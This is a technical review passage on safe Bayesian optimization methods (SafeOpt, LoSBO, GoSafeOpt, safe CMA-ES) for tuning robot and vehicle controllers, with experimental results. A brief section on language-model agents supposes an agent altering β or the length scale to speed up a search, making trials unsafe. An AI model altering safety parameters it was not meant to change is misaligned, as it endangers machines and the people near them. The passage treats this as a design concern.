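Engineers often set constants like β by trial and error. Here, the trials needed to tune β could themselves be unsafe, because their safety depends on β.

### Two experiments with β = 2

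The first experiment tested only the intervals. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one parameter. For each function, they produced 10,000 data sets, each with 100 noisy measurements at random settings. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel, length scale and noise level to each data set, then checked whether the true function stayed inside the β = 2 bounds over the whole range. On average, the function left the bounds in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets.

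The results varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882 around the average of 2,727. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 4,450, which would require every function to leave the bounds either always or never. The measured value is close to that maximum, so β = 2 was nearly always wide enough for some functions and nearly always failed for others, and an engineer with a new machine does not know which kind of function it has.

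A function can leave the bounds without causing harm, either because the return is above the upper bound or because the search never visits the region where the error occurs. The second experiment therefore ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on a single function, starting each run from a random safe setting. The GP again had the correct noise level, and the Lipschitz constant was 10% above the function's steepest slope. The threshold was slightly below the function's average value, which left large unsafe regions. In 2,862 of the 10,000 runs, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting.

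The researchers chose this function because it showed significant violations, according to the published version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They argue that safety has to hold for every possible function, so one bad case is enough. That is a fair test of a guarantee, but it does not show how often SafeOpt fails in general. In a comparison over 100 functions, an average of 3.95% of runs were unsafe, and the worst function had the same rate as the selected one, 28.62%.

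Neither rate predicts what would happen on a given machine, because both depend on the size and roughness of the artificial functions, the noise, and the position of the threshold. A machine whose return changes gently, or whose threshold lies far below its usual returns, might never have an unsafe trial. But a real search could also do worse, because the GP in these tests had the correct kernel and length scale, which are not known in advance for a real machine.

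### Computing a valid β

Newer theory allows much smaller values of β than the original proof, which led to about 280 in the previous section's example. Fiedler and colleagues put one of these newer formulas into SafeOpt and call the result Real-β-SafeOpt. If the noise is Gaussian and the GP has its correct variance σₙ², the formula is

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

K is the matrix of kernel similarities between the settings tried so far, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one interval is ever wrong. The determinant grows with every trial, and grows most when the new setting is far from the earlier ones.

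B is an upper limit on the return function's norm, the measure of roughness that SafeOpt's proof also uses, though there B limited its square. With the squared exponential kernel, the similarity to a fixed setting forms a smooth bump around it. Adding up such bumps, each with its own centre θᵢ and height αᵢ (positive or negative), gives a function

f(θ) = Σ αᵢ k(θ, θᵢ)

whose norm is

‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ) )

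The kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) consists of all the functions that such sums can build or approach in this norm. If the kernel's bump has height 1, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. A sharp change requires tall bumps that nearly cancel each other, which makes the norm large. A function that falls from 1 to −1 over two length scales has a norm of at least 1.5, and the same fall over half a length scale requires a norm of at least 4.1.

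The norm therefore depends on both the kernel and the machine. If an engineer doubles the assumed length scale, the same drop becomes twice as sharp relative to that length scale, and B has to be larger.

Fiedler and colleagues used functions with a norm of 10. With B = 10, a δ of 1%, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a β of about 13.7 after one trial. The interval at the setting just tried extends about 1.4 on either side of the prediction, compared with 0.2 for β = 2. When Fiedler and colleagues ran Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm on the function that had caused 2,862 unsafe runs, none of the 10,000 runs was unsafe.

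### When the norm bound is wrong

The researchers also tested the formula with norm bounds that were too low and too high. The table shows the results for all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each. The final score measures the search's progress from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that could not start | Final score |
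|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The guarantee limits unsafe runs to at most 1% on each function separately. With B = 2.5, more than 13% of runs on the worst function were unsafe, although the average across functions was 0.86%. The guarantee failed even though β was always above 2.5, and so larger than the usual constant.

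Overestimating the norm is safe but can keep the algorithm from exploring. With a bound twice the true norm, the intervals were so wide that about two thirds of the runs could not start exploring. Even with the correct bound, almost a third could not.

On a real machine nobody knows the norm. It has several exact mathematical descriptions, for example as a kind of energy that grows when a function oscillates rapidly, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which an engineer could turn ordinary knowledge about a machine into an upper bound. Measurements give only lower bounds. Ten similar returns near the starting setting are compatible with a small norm, but also with a very large one if the robot falls over at settings just beyond those tested.

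Some recent work tries to estimate the norm instead of assuming it, such as a 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues that Stenger and colleagues cite. Any estimate from safe trials needs a further assumption about how the untested region resembles the tested one, because a sudden drop that no trial has reached does not affect the data. Other researchers are trying to tighten the intervals. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives a new error bound for GPs with Gaussian noise and demonstrates it on a numerical example.

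In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues still describe choosing β and the GP's settings before a search as an open problem. They call for a demonstration beyond a laboratory test rig.

### Wrong GP settings in autonomous racing

A correctly calculated β does not guarantee safety if the GP's hyperparameters are wrong. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues gave the GP a length scale four times too long. Real-β-SafeOpt then ran unsafe trials, because the GP's uncertainty estimates were too low for settings far from its data.

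Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) used safe Bayesian optimization with β = 2 to tune one parameter of a full-size autonomous race car, a factor that scaled the highest accelerations its trajectory planner could use. They reported safety violations and, as Stenger and colleagues recount, traced them to misspecified GP settings. A one-parameter search is about as simple as safe Bayesian optimization gets, so such violations are not limited to complicated controllers.

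Many teams now fix the GP's hyperparameters before the search begins instead of refitting them after each trial. Most choose a short length scale and a kernel that assumes a fairly rough function, which keeps the search close to policies it has already tried. Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose the hyperparameters for an unknown function.

One option is to learn the GP priors from data. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes a way to choose priors that keep the search safe, and reports faster progress on a high-precision motion system without loss of safety. This approach requires data from tasks similar to the new one.

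### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose taking the GP out of the safety test altogether. Their method, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), adds a setting θ′ to the safe set if a trial at some safe setting θ measured a return y with

y − E − L · |θ′ − θ| ≥ h

where E is the largest possible error in one measurement. The true return at θ is at least y − E, and the rest of the argument is the same as for SafeOpt. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

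With the previous section's threshold of 3 and L = 4, a measured return of 5 with an error of at most 0.2 certifies as safe every setting within (5 − 0.2 − 3)/4 = 0.45 of the one measured.

The GP now determines only which safe setting to try next. A poor length scale or a small β can slow the search but not make it unsafe, so engineers can adjust both freely, even during a run.

Fiedler and colleagues suggest considering an E of twice the noise limit, so that noise cannot push the measured return of a safe trial below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. In the example, doubling E to 0.4 reduces the certified distance from 0.45 to 0.4.

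On the same kind of test functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and only 0.018% of its runs could not start. This safety was expected because the researchers measured each function's slope on a fine grid and gave LoSBO a valid L. The more informative result is its average final score of 90.90%, compared with 82.45% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. LoSBO chose its trials using β = 2, an optimistic setting that had made SafeOpt unsafe but helped LoSBO explore.

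With this change, SafeOpt's proof that the search gets close to the best setting it can safely reach no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some unusual functions, although they did not come across one.

LoSBO also inherits SafeOpt's grid and its difficulty with more than about three parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid. Each trial certifies a ball of settings around it, with radius

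r = (y − E − h) / L

and the safe set consists of these balls and the initial safe settings. A standard optimizer finds the highest upper confidence bound inside each ball, and the machine runs the best setting from all of them. On functions of one parameter, this variant did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The researchers also tested it on functions of two, six and ten parameters, but compared it there only with random search.

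### The Lipschitz constant must also be known

LoSBO replaces one unknown number, the norm, with two others, the limits L and E. The original SafeOpt already needed L, so LoSBO requires less in that respect. But SafeOpt could combine many trials into one estimate, whereas LoSBO's safety depends entirely on the two limits.

Setting L too low is dangerous. If the true constant in the example were 8 instead of 4, the return could fall from 4.8 to 1.2 within the certified distance of 0.45, below the threshold of 3. The experiments included wrong norms and wrong length scales, but none ran LoSBO with L set too low.

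Trials on the machine cannot safely determine L, and the same is true of the inverted pendulum's worst-case bound. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest using physical knowledge or a detailed simulator instead. They do not claim that L is always available, but they argue that it has a meaning engineers can judge, such as how much the return can change if a gain changes by 0.1. Nobody can make the corresponding judgment about an RKHS norm.

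This advantage does not extend to every machine. If a robot's return jumps at the point where it starts to fall, no finite L exists. The engineer would then need a safety measurement that changes gradually as the robot approaches a fall, such as its largest tilt. The noise limit can also fail. A lucky trial, perhaps with a tailwind, could score more than E above the setting's average and lead the method to certify settings that are too far away.

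*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several limits and used it to tune the controller that steers a self-driving car along a planned path. Each trial was one lap of a test track. Every safety function had its own L and E, and a setting had to pass the test for all of them.

In simulation, the method performed about as well as the version of SafeOpt that handles several limits. On the real car, it improved the initial controller without the car leaving the track or breaking any other limit. Menn and colleagues say that engineers can get a reasonable estimate of L from simulation data or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much small changes in each parameter affect the results. This is easier for cars because manufacturers usually have detailed simulators. The safe laps show that the method can work on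 hardware, but they do not show that the estimates of L were correct. An estimate that is too low causes a violation only if the search reaches a place where the true slope is steeper than the estimate.

### The case for a fixed β

With a fixed β, SafeOpt and its variants have tuned quadrotors, rotating drives, legged robots and an inverted pendulum, often without a reported failure. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge these successes, and Stenger and colleagues write that a fixed β can still produce useful "cautious" behaviour.

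The record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Most hardware studies run only a few searches, so their reports of success can't show whether a method never fails or fails in one search out of 25. If 3.95% of searches with β = 2 were unsafe, as in the comparison over 100 functions, a team that ran one search would see no violation 96% of the time. The 2026 review includes 16 safe-exploration studies. If each had run one search at that failure rate, there would be about a 52% chance that none of them saw a violation.

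For many machines, a method that fails this rarely is good enough. An engineer tuning a drive with an emergency stop may prefer β = 2 to a computed value that prevents almost a third of searches from starting. Fiedler and colleagues object to calling this a guarantee. They group SafeOpt with a fixed β with cautious methods such as the one that tuned the inverted pendulum, and argue that it does not ensure that hard safety limits are met in practice.

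"On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization" does not rank the fixed β against Real-β-SafeOpt on performance, because it treats the two as solutions to different problems. If a team tries several values of β and keeps one that causes no safety violations, any violations during that tuning count too.

### Language-model agents that steer the tuning

Researchers have begun to add large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to Bayesian optimization. Stenger and colleagues describe a 2024 method, LLAMBO, in which the model suggests starting points and further settings to try, and a 2025 method, BORA, in which it contributes knowledge about the task. For controller tuning, they point to *agentic* Bayesian optimization, which Brunzema and colleagues proposed in 2026. An agent would read the requirements, documentation and controller code, take advice from an expert, and use these to guide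 and adapt the search.

This could reduce the number of trials, because a manual may already state which gains make a motor oscillate. But Stenger and colleagues say that important questions about safety and reliability remain open, and that these methods still need thorough tests on real hardware.

The harm a mistaken agent could do depends on what it can change. In SafeOpt, the length scale and β determine the safe set, so an agent that adjusted them to speed up a slow search could make the next trial unsafe. In LoSBO, the same adjustments would affect only the choice among settings already certified. The program could then let an agent suggest any setting and reject those outside the safe set, as long as the agent could not change L, E, the threshold or the recorded measurements.

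## A robot arm that crossed to a separate safe region

A wrong confidence interval can let SafeOpt run an unsafe trial. Even with perfect intervals, SafeOpt can miss a better safe region, because it only expands outwards from the safe settings it starts with and cannot cross the unsafe ones around them. GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt can reach such a region by trying settings that they cannot certify as safe in advance. They monitor the machine during each trial and switch to a known safe policy if it is about to break a limit.

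### Two safe intervals with a gap between them

*BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to suppress damaging pressure waves in gas turbines, gives an example with one parameter that ranges from 0 to 16. Settings from 0.5 to 9 are safe, those between 9 and 12.5 are unsafe, and those from 12.5 to 15 are safe again. With the paper's costs converted to returns, the best setting in the lower safe interval is about 7.5, with a return of −101, and the best in the upper one is 14, with a return of 155. SafeOpt started in the lower interval, found the best setting there, and never reached 14.

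More trials would not have helped. Suppose a setting in the left interval is a distance d from the gap, and its safety value is m above the threshold. That margin has to shrink to zero by the edge of the gap, so a correct Lipschitz constant L is at least m/d. SafeOpt certifies settings up to a distance of m/L at most, and

L ≥ m/d  means  m/L ≤ d

so the certified settings end at the edge of the gap or before it. Only a wrong L or a wrong interval could carry the search across.

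An engineer could supply a safe seed in each region, but would need to know where the regions are. Recent methods related to SafeOpt have the same limit. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) both describe searches that test only settings inside the current safe set.

### Interrupting a trial

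SafeOpt chooses a setting and receives a score when the trial ends. But a robot's sensors measure its state, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, many times a second, and the program can change the policy after any measurement. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses these measurements and policy changes during a trial to make global exploration safe.

To interrupt a trial, the program needs a backup policy that works from the state the robot is in at that moment. Gains that balance an upright pole may fail once the pole is leaning and falling fast. GoSafe therefore makes safety depend on the starting state x as well as on the setting θ:

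s(θ, x) = minimum over time of s̄(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t in a trial that starts from x, and s̄ is a safety measurement at a single moment, such as the distance to a wall. The safe set now consists of pairs of a setting and a state from which that setting is safe.

GoSafe starts with ordinary SafeOpt trials from the normal starting state. Once these yield little new information, it also varies the starting state, but runs only pairs of policy and starting state that it has already certified as safe. These trials show which states each policy can keep the machine safe from. GoSafe then searches globally, trying policy settings from anywhere in the range. If the state reaches the border of the region for which GoSafe knows a backup policy, GoSafe switches to that backup for the rest of the trial. If the global search began earlier, this region would be small and GoSafe would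 have to interrupt many trials.

GoSafe maps the starting states on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 values for each variable, two variables give 400 combinations and six give 64 million. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) consider GoSafe impractical for more than three variables. Their robot arm has six, the position and velocity of its gripper in three directions.

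### Backups from trials already run

GoSafeOpt skips the trials that map the starting states. Suppose a policy kept the arm away from a wall throughout a trial in which the arm passed through some state x. The same policy is then a safe backup whenever the arm is at x, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the policy. Every safe trial therefore supplies a backup for each state the robot measured, without extra trials.

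During a global trial, the program compares the current state x with its stored pairs of policies θᵢ and states xᵢ. The trial continues as long as at least one pair satisfies

l(θᵢ) − Lₓ · ( ‖x − xᵢ‖ + Ξ ) ≥ h

where l(θᵢ) is the lower confidence bound on the policy's safety, Lₓ limits how fast safety can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement. If no pair passes, the program switches to the backup with the largest value of l(θᵢ) − Lₓ‖x − xᵢ‖.

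In an invented example that ignores speed, safety is the distance to a wall, h is zero, Lₓ is 2, and a stored policy has a lower bound of 6 centimetres. The arm moves at most 0.5 centimetres between measurements, so the trial can continue while the arm is within 6/2 − 0.5 = 2.5 centimetres of the stored state. If the arm is 2.4 centimetres away at one measurement, it will be at most 2.9 centimetres away at the next, and from there the backup still keeps it at least 6 − 2 × 2.9 = 0.2 centimetres from the wall. If measurements were a fifth as frequent, the arm could move 2.5 centimetres between them, and the program would have to interrupt any trial in which the arm was more than 0.5 centimetres from the stored state.

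When a global trial ends without an interruption, its setting joins the safe set and the states it visited become new backups. GoSafeOpt then runs SafeOpt around this setting, which may lie in a separate safe region. After an interrupted trial, GoSafeOpt records the setting and the state where it switched, so that it does not repeat the trial. The setting may still be safe, because the interruption shows only that no known backup was close enough. If later trials provide one, the setting becomes available again.

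In the basic version, the global search begins only when the local search has converged. To save trials, Sukhija and colleagues switch to it after a fixed number of local trials. They tested this on a simulated one-parameter system with two separate safe regions. The search reached the better region sooner with five local trials per round than with ten. With one, it got stuck at a poor setting, presumably because it had collected too few backups.

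### What the guarantee adds to SafeOpt's assumptions

If SafeOpt's assumptions and a few others hold, both methods keep the machine within its limits throughout every trial, including trials they interrupt, with probability at least 1 − δ. The machine must also measure its full state often enough that it cannot move far between measurements, and the backup must take effect before the state changes much.

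Neither Lₓ nor Ξ is known in advance. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating Ξ with controlled experiments, for example by running the initial safe policy. But if that policy is cautious, it may move the arm slowly, and the estimate could be too low for an untested policy that moves the arm much further between two measurements. For noisy sensors, the researchers add an allowance to Ξ, which makes interruptions more frequent.

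The search is also less global than its name suggests, because it can find the best setting only if some trial in that setting's region stays close to states with known backups. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this often holds, because good policies tend to pass through states that other safe policies have visited. It might not hold for a fast throwing motion. If every cautious throw is slow, the program will interrupt each fast one as soon as the arm speeds up, and the search will never identify fast throws as safe.

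### Results on a pendulum and a robot arm

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, the same type that the cautious search described earlier tuned. Sukhija and colleagues used a Franka arm with seven joints, first in simulation and then on hardware. In some tests they compared their methods with the type of constrained Bayesian optimization used in the iCub study.

| Test | Parameters | GoSafe or GoSafeOpt | SafeOpt | Constrained BO |
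|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pendulum | 2 | Best controller, no falls | Slightly worse controller | Similar to GoSafe, 10 and 7 failures in two runs |
| Simulated arm, reaching a point | 2 | Near-optimal, 0.1% of trials unsafe | Hardly any improvement, no unsafe trials | Not tested |
| Simulated arm, following a path | 4 | Clearly better than SafeOpt, no unsafe trials | No unsafe trials | Similar to GoSafeOpt, more than 15 unsafe trials on average |
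| Real arm, following a path | 3 | Clearly better than SafeOpt, no unsafe trials | No unsafe trials | Not tested |

On the pendulum, the search tuned two gains and had to keep both the pole and the arm within 90 degrees of their central positions. It ran 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 to explore starting states before the global search began. Most global trials were interrupted, but one eventually revealed a second safe region with a slightly better controller. Constrained Bayesian optimization found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in the other. Baumann and colleagues had given its surrogate a length scale ten times longer to make it explore faster, so the methods differed in more than their treatment of safety. On a machine as sturdy as this pendulum, an engineer might reasonably accept ten failures to save more than 90 trials.

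The reaching task gives the clearest evidence that GoSafeOpt can cross an unsafe gap, because a grid search in the simulator had mapped the safe settings and found a separate safe region. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started, while GoSafeOpt reached the separate region and ended within 0.007 of the best return on the grid. About four of GoSafeOpt's 4,000 trials (0.1%) were unsafe, all in its local SafeOpt stage and none in trials with a backup ready.

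On the real arm, GoSafeOpt tuned how stiffly the controller pulled the gripper back to its path in each of three directions. The gripper had to stay clear of a wall. The arm measured its state 250 times a second, and the program checked 100 times a second whether to switch to the backup. In one global trial the gripper headed for the wall, and the backup turned it away. After 50 trials, GoSafeOpt had settled on stiffnesses 20% above the manufacturer's values in two directions, the highest the search allowed, and the arm followed the path more accurately than with the manufacturer's controller.

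Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real arm had separate safe regions. GoSafeOpt may have done better there by jumping ahead to settings that SafeOpt would have reached with more trials. That would still be useful when few trials are possible, but it would not mean that GoSafeOpt had crossed between separate safe regions. The three runs totalled 150 trials, so even with no violations the true violation rate could be as high as 2%.

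The theorems do not strictly cover these experiments either. Both groups kept β constant, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* shows how a constant β can void the guarantee. Both also used simplified rules for deciding when to switch. Sukhija and colleagues chose the distances in their rules using a simulator, then fine-tuned the remaining values in controlled trials on the arm.

### Failures that a backup cannot undo

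Suppose a gripper moves towards a wall at 1 metre per second, and the motors can slow it by at most 10 metres per second every second. It needs

v² / 2a = 1² / (2 × 10) = 0.05 metres

to stop. If the program switches policies when the gripper is 3 centimetres from the wall, the gripper will hit it whatever the backup does.

GoSafeOpt should prevent this by switching earlier. The state includes the gripper's speed, and no safe trial can have passed within 3 centimetres of the wall at that speed, so the program has no suitable backup for that state and must switch before the arm gets there. But this works only if Lₓ and Ξ are large enough and the measurements are current. With a sensor delay of 20 milliseconds, a gripper moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second is 2 centimetres closer to it than the measurements show.

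A limit on contact force would be harder to enforce. When two hard surfaces meet, the force can rise within a millisecond, and the arm's program checked only every ten milliseconds. An engineer would have to limit distance or speed instead, so that the warning comes before contact.

A backup policy is also useless once the motors have shut down, as they did when the jumping robot Solo drew too much current. Once a robot has left the ground, no policy can prevent the landing. The program would have to interrupt a dangerous jump during the push-off, while the motors still work and the feet can still stop the body.

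A backup also cannot undo wear like that in Leo's gears, and a sudden change of policy may add to the wear by reversing the torque. Sukhija and colleagues exclude limits on accumulated quantities because each part of an interrupted trial can stay below such a limit while the total exceeds it.

### Later methods

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, extended GoSafeOpt to a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They gave the surrogate a description of the gait as an extra input, so that trials of a trot could help tune a crawl. Three runs on hardware produced no violations. The tuned robot recovered from pushes and kept its balance with socks on its feet, whereas with the initial gains it tended to crash. In simulation, GoSafeOpt did nearly as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization, which broke the limit in 4.7% of trots and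 8% of crawls. Widmer and colleagues warn that wrong settings for the backup rule can make global exploration unsafe or prevent it.

Other methods look for separate regions without a backup. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses data from a related task, which can show that settings beyond the gap are probably safe. In tests on artificial functions, it found several separate regions, while methods without the extra data stayed near their seed. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts a setting if the upper end of its safety interval is above the threshold. This lets the search reach distant regions, but the safety guarantee is weak. If the upper end is half a standard deviation above the prediction, the setting has only about a 31% chance of being at least as safe as the upper end.

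Backups can also protect a machine from accumulated costs. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data and let a learner try to improve on it. Apart from a discount on later costs, their method, SOOPER, lets the learner act as long as

C + Q(x, u) < d

where C is the cost so far in the trial, d is the budget, and Q is a pessimistic prediction of the further cost if the machine carries out command u and the cautious policy then takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the learner may act if Q is 3 but not if it is 4.

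The learner practises in a learned model of the machine, where a simulated trial ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives only a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn, which favours better behaviour that does not trigger the switch. In five runs on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, SOOPER stayed within its safety limit and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

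Wendl and colleagues criticize an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that works in any state. Their own proof also relies on a strong assumption, that from every state the cautious policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy. The proof limits only the expected cost of a trial, so a single trial can still go over budget.

If the fallback policy takes over too readily, the learned policy rarely acts. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) measures this on a simulated pendulum, where success means reaching a goal. When the learned policy was poor, the most cautious setting used the fallback for 99.5% of commands and always succeeded. A looser setting used it for 55.5% of commands and succeeded 72% of the time. With a well-trained policy, the same looser setting always succeeded and earned a higher return than either policy alone, although the fallback still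 chose nearly three quarters of the commands.

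## An evolution strategy that sets its first step from known safe settings

In CMA-ES, the optimizer whose search diverged in the benchmark, the initial step size σ determines how far the first trials land from any settings the machine has already run. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) introduces safe CMA-ES, which calculates σ from settings already known to be safe and pulls back later draws that look too risky. Like SafeOpt, it relies on a limit L on how steeply safety can change, but it estimates L during the search instead of asking the engineer for it. That estimate can be too low, so the method doesn't guarantee safety.

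### From a slope to a safe distance

Safe CMA-ES measures distances in units of the search distribution's current spread,

z = C^(−1/2) · (θ − m) / σ

so a setting one standard deviation from the centre is at distance 1, whatever its direction. After each batch, the program fits a Gaussian process to the safety measurements from the last five batches, which is 40 trials with five parameters and 60 with 20. It then looks for the steepest slope of the GP's mean within three units of the centre along each axis:

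L = max ‖∇μ(z)‖

Like the estimate for the inverted pendulum's worst-case bound, this one misses a steep drop that no trial has reached. The kernel also assumes a very smooth function, because its length scale is fixed at eight times the number of parameters. With 20 parameters, two typical draws lie about 6.3 units apart, and the kernel gives their safety values a correlation of 0.999.

As in the grid-free variant of LoSBO, each recent safe trial then gets a ball of settings around it, with radius

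rᵢ = ( s(θᵢ) − h ) / L

If there are several safety functions, the smallest radius counts. The machine runs any draw that lands inside a ball. When a draw lands outside all of them, the program finds the ball with the nearest surface and moves the draw straight towards that ball's centre until it reaches the surface:

z̃ = zᵢ + ( rᵢ / ‖z − zᵢ‖ ) · ( z − zᵢ )

With the numbers from the SafeOpt example (a result of 5, a threshold of 3 and L = 4), the radius is again 0.5, so a draw 2 units from the safe setting moves three quarters of the way back to it. CMA-ES then updates its distribution with the moved settings.

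This limits how far a trial can land even if σ grows, whereas ordinary CMA-ES has no such limit. But a moved draw lands exactly where the worst-case safety value equals the threshold, at 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3. If the true slope is 5 instead of 4, safety there could be as low as 5 − 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is below the threshold.

The scaled coordinates can make the balls much more useful. Suppose one gain changes the safety measurement by 10 per unit and another by 1, and a safe trial is 5 above the threshold. In the original units, L is about 10 and the ball extends 0.5 along both gains. If the search distribution has a spread of 0.1 for the first gain and 1 for the second, L is about 1.4 per scaled unit, and the ball extends 0.35 along the first gain and 3.5 along the second. But CMA-ES adapts the shape of the search distribution to the returns, so the scaling helps only if the gains that strongly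 affect the return also strongly affect safety.

### The first step

The search starts at the safe seed with the highest return. If r is the radius of the ball around it, the corrected step size is

σ_first = σ₀ · min( 1, r / √q )

where σ₀ is the step size the engineer asked for. The squared distance of a draw from the centre, in scaled units, stays below q 90% of the time. The aim is that about 90% of the first draws land inside the ball and need no moving.

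The value of √q is 3.04 with five parameters and 5.33 with 20. If σ₀ is 2 and the safe radius is 1, the first step is 2/3.04 = 0.66 with five parameters and 2/5.33 = 0.38 with 20. Dividing by √q accounts for draws landing further from the centre as the number of parameters grows.

The first estimate of L is at least 100, and with a single seed the program uses exactly 100. This can make the first step far too small. In one test by Uchida and colleagues, a trial is safe as long as the first parameter is zero or less. If that parameter is −2 in the seed and σ₀ = 2, safety changes by 2 per scaled unit, so the correct radius is 2/2 = 1, as in the example above.

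| | L = 2 (true slope) | L = 100 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe radius in scaled units | 1 | 0.02 |
| First step, 5 parameters | 0.66 | 0.013 |
| First step, 20 parameters | 0.38 | 0.0075 |

With five parameters, σ would take about 15 batches (120 trials) to grow back to 0.66, even if the evolution path stayed at twice its expected length.

The effect of the minimum also depends on the units of the safety measurement. If a robot's distance to a wall changes by 0.5 metres per scaled unit, a minimum of 100 makes the search 200 times too cautious. If the distance is measured in millimetres, the same slope is 500, so the minimum has no effect.

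The published program is even more cautious in its first batch. Debian's packaged copy of the code, *safe_cma.py*, calculates L in the coordinates of σ₀ and does not convert it after shrinking the step. In the five-parameter example, the ball around the seed should have a radius of 3.04 in the new, smaller units, but the program gives it a radius of 1. About 4% of draws land inside that ball instead of 90%, and the program has to move nearly all the others. The extra caution ends after that batch, when the program estimates L again in the current coordinates.

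### Raising L when data are few or trials fail

Two factors increase the estimate of L when it is likely to be too low. The first applies until the program has data from five full batches. With N trials so far, it multiplies L by

τ = 10^(1/N)

Ten seeds raise L by 26% whether there are five parameters or 20, although they provide much less information about 20. Ten points span only nine directions, and the GP estimates no slope in the others. If safety has a constant slope and the seeds are placed at random, the estimate with 20 parameters will typically be about two thirds of the true slope. Raising it by 26% still leaves it about 15% too low.

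If a share v of the trials in a batch was unsafe, the program multiplies the second factor, ρ, by 10^v. Two unsafe trials in a batch of eight therefore raise L by 78%, and a batch with only unsafe trials raises it tenfold. After each batch without a violation, ρ falls by 37% with five parameters and by 11% with 20, until it is back at 1. Adjusting ρ this way helps prevent further violations but not the first one.

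When Uchida and colleagues switched off τ, unsafe trials occasionally occurred on a five-parameter function that had none with τ on. Making τ stronger reduced unsafe trials on one 20-parameter function but slowed the search on another. They conclude that the right strength depends on the problem. As with β in SafeOpt, an engineer could not tune τ on a machine without risking unsafe trials.

### Tests on mathematical functions

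Uchida and colleagues ran their searches on the sphere, ellipsoidal and Rosenbrock functions and on a reversed ellipsoid, in which the steep and flat parameters swap places. Each function had 5 or 20 parameters, ranging from −5 to 5. They started every search with ten safe seeds and an intended step size of 2, and repeated each search 50 times.

They compared safe CMA-ES with plain CMA-ES, a version with a standard method for handling constraints, and a version with *violation avoidance*. This last method, from 2009, finds the earlier trial nearest to each draw. If that trial was unsafe, it discards the draw and tries again. It needs no surrogate, and its inventors used it in experiments on a real diesel engine. But when every trial so far has been safe, the method accepts any draw, however distant, so it cannot prevent the first violation.

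The first test covered the early part of a search, up to 1,000 trials. A trial counted as unsafe if its return was worse than the median over the whole range, so half of the range was unsafe. With five parameters, safe CMA-ES optimized the functions well, and more than 75% of its runs had no unsafe trial. Violation avoidance had about as many unsafe trials as plain CMA-ES.

With 20 parameters, safe CMA-ES ran unsafe trials in its first few batches on the ellipsoid and Rosenbrock functions, and only safe ones after that. Uchida and colleagues attribute this to the GP having too little data. It did not happen on the sphere function, probably because L has a minimum of 100. The sphere's steepest slope in the safe region is about 50 per scaled unit at the start, so the minimum leaves a comfortable margin but slows progress. On the ellipsoid, slopes reach the millions, so the minimum gives no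 protection.

In the second test, the first parameter had to stay at or below zero, and the best setting lay on that limit. The searches could run for up to 50,000 trials with five parameters and 200,000 with 20. The median number of unsafe trials for safe CMA-ES was zero on every function, though up to half of its runs could still have had violations. The other methods' medians kept rising. Safe CMA-ES needed more trials than the other methods on most functions, and almost twice as many on the 20-parameter reversed ellipsoid. On the sphere function it stalled early, which Uchida and colleagues attribute to an L that was too high and a first step that was too small. Their explanation fits the calculation in the table.

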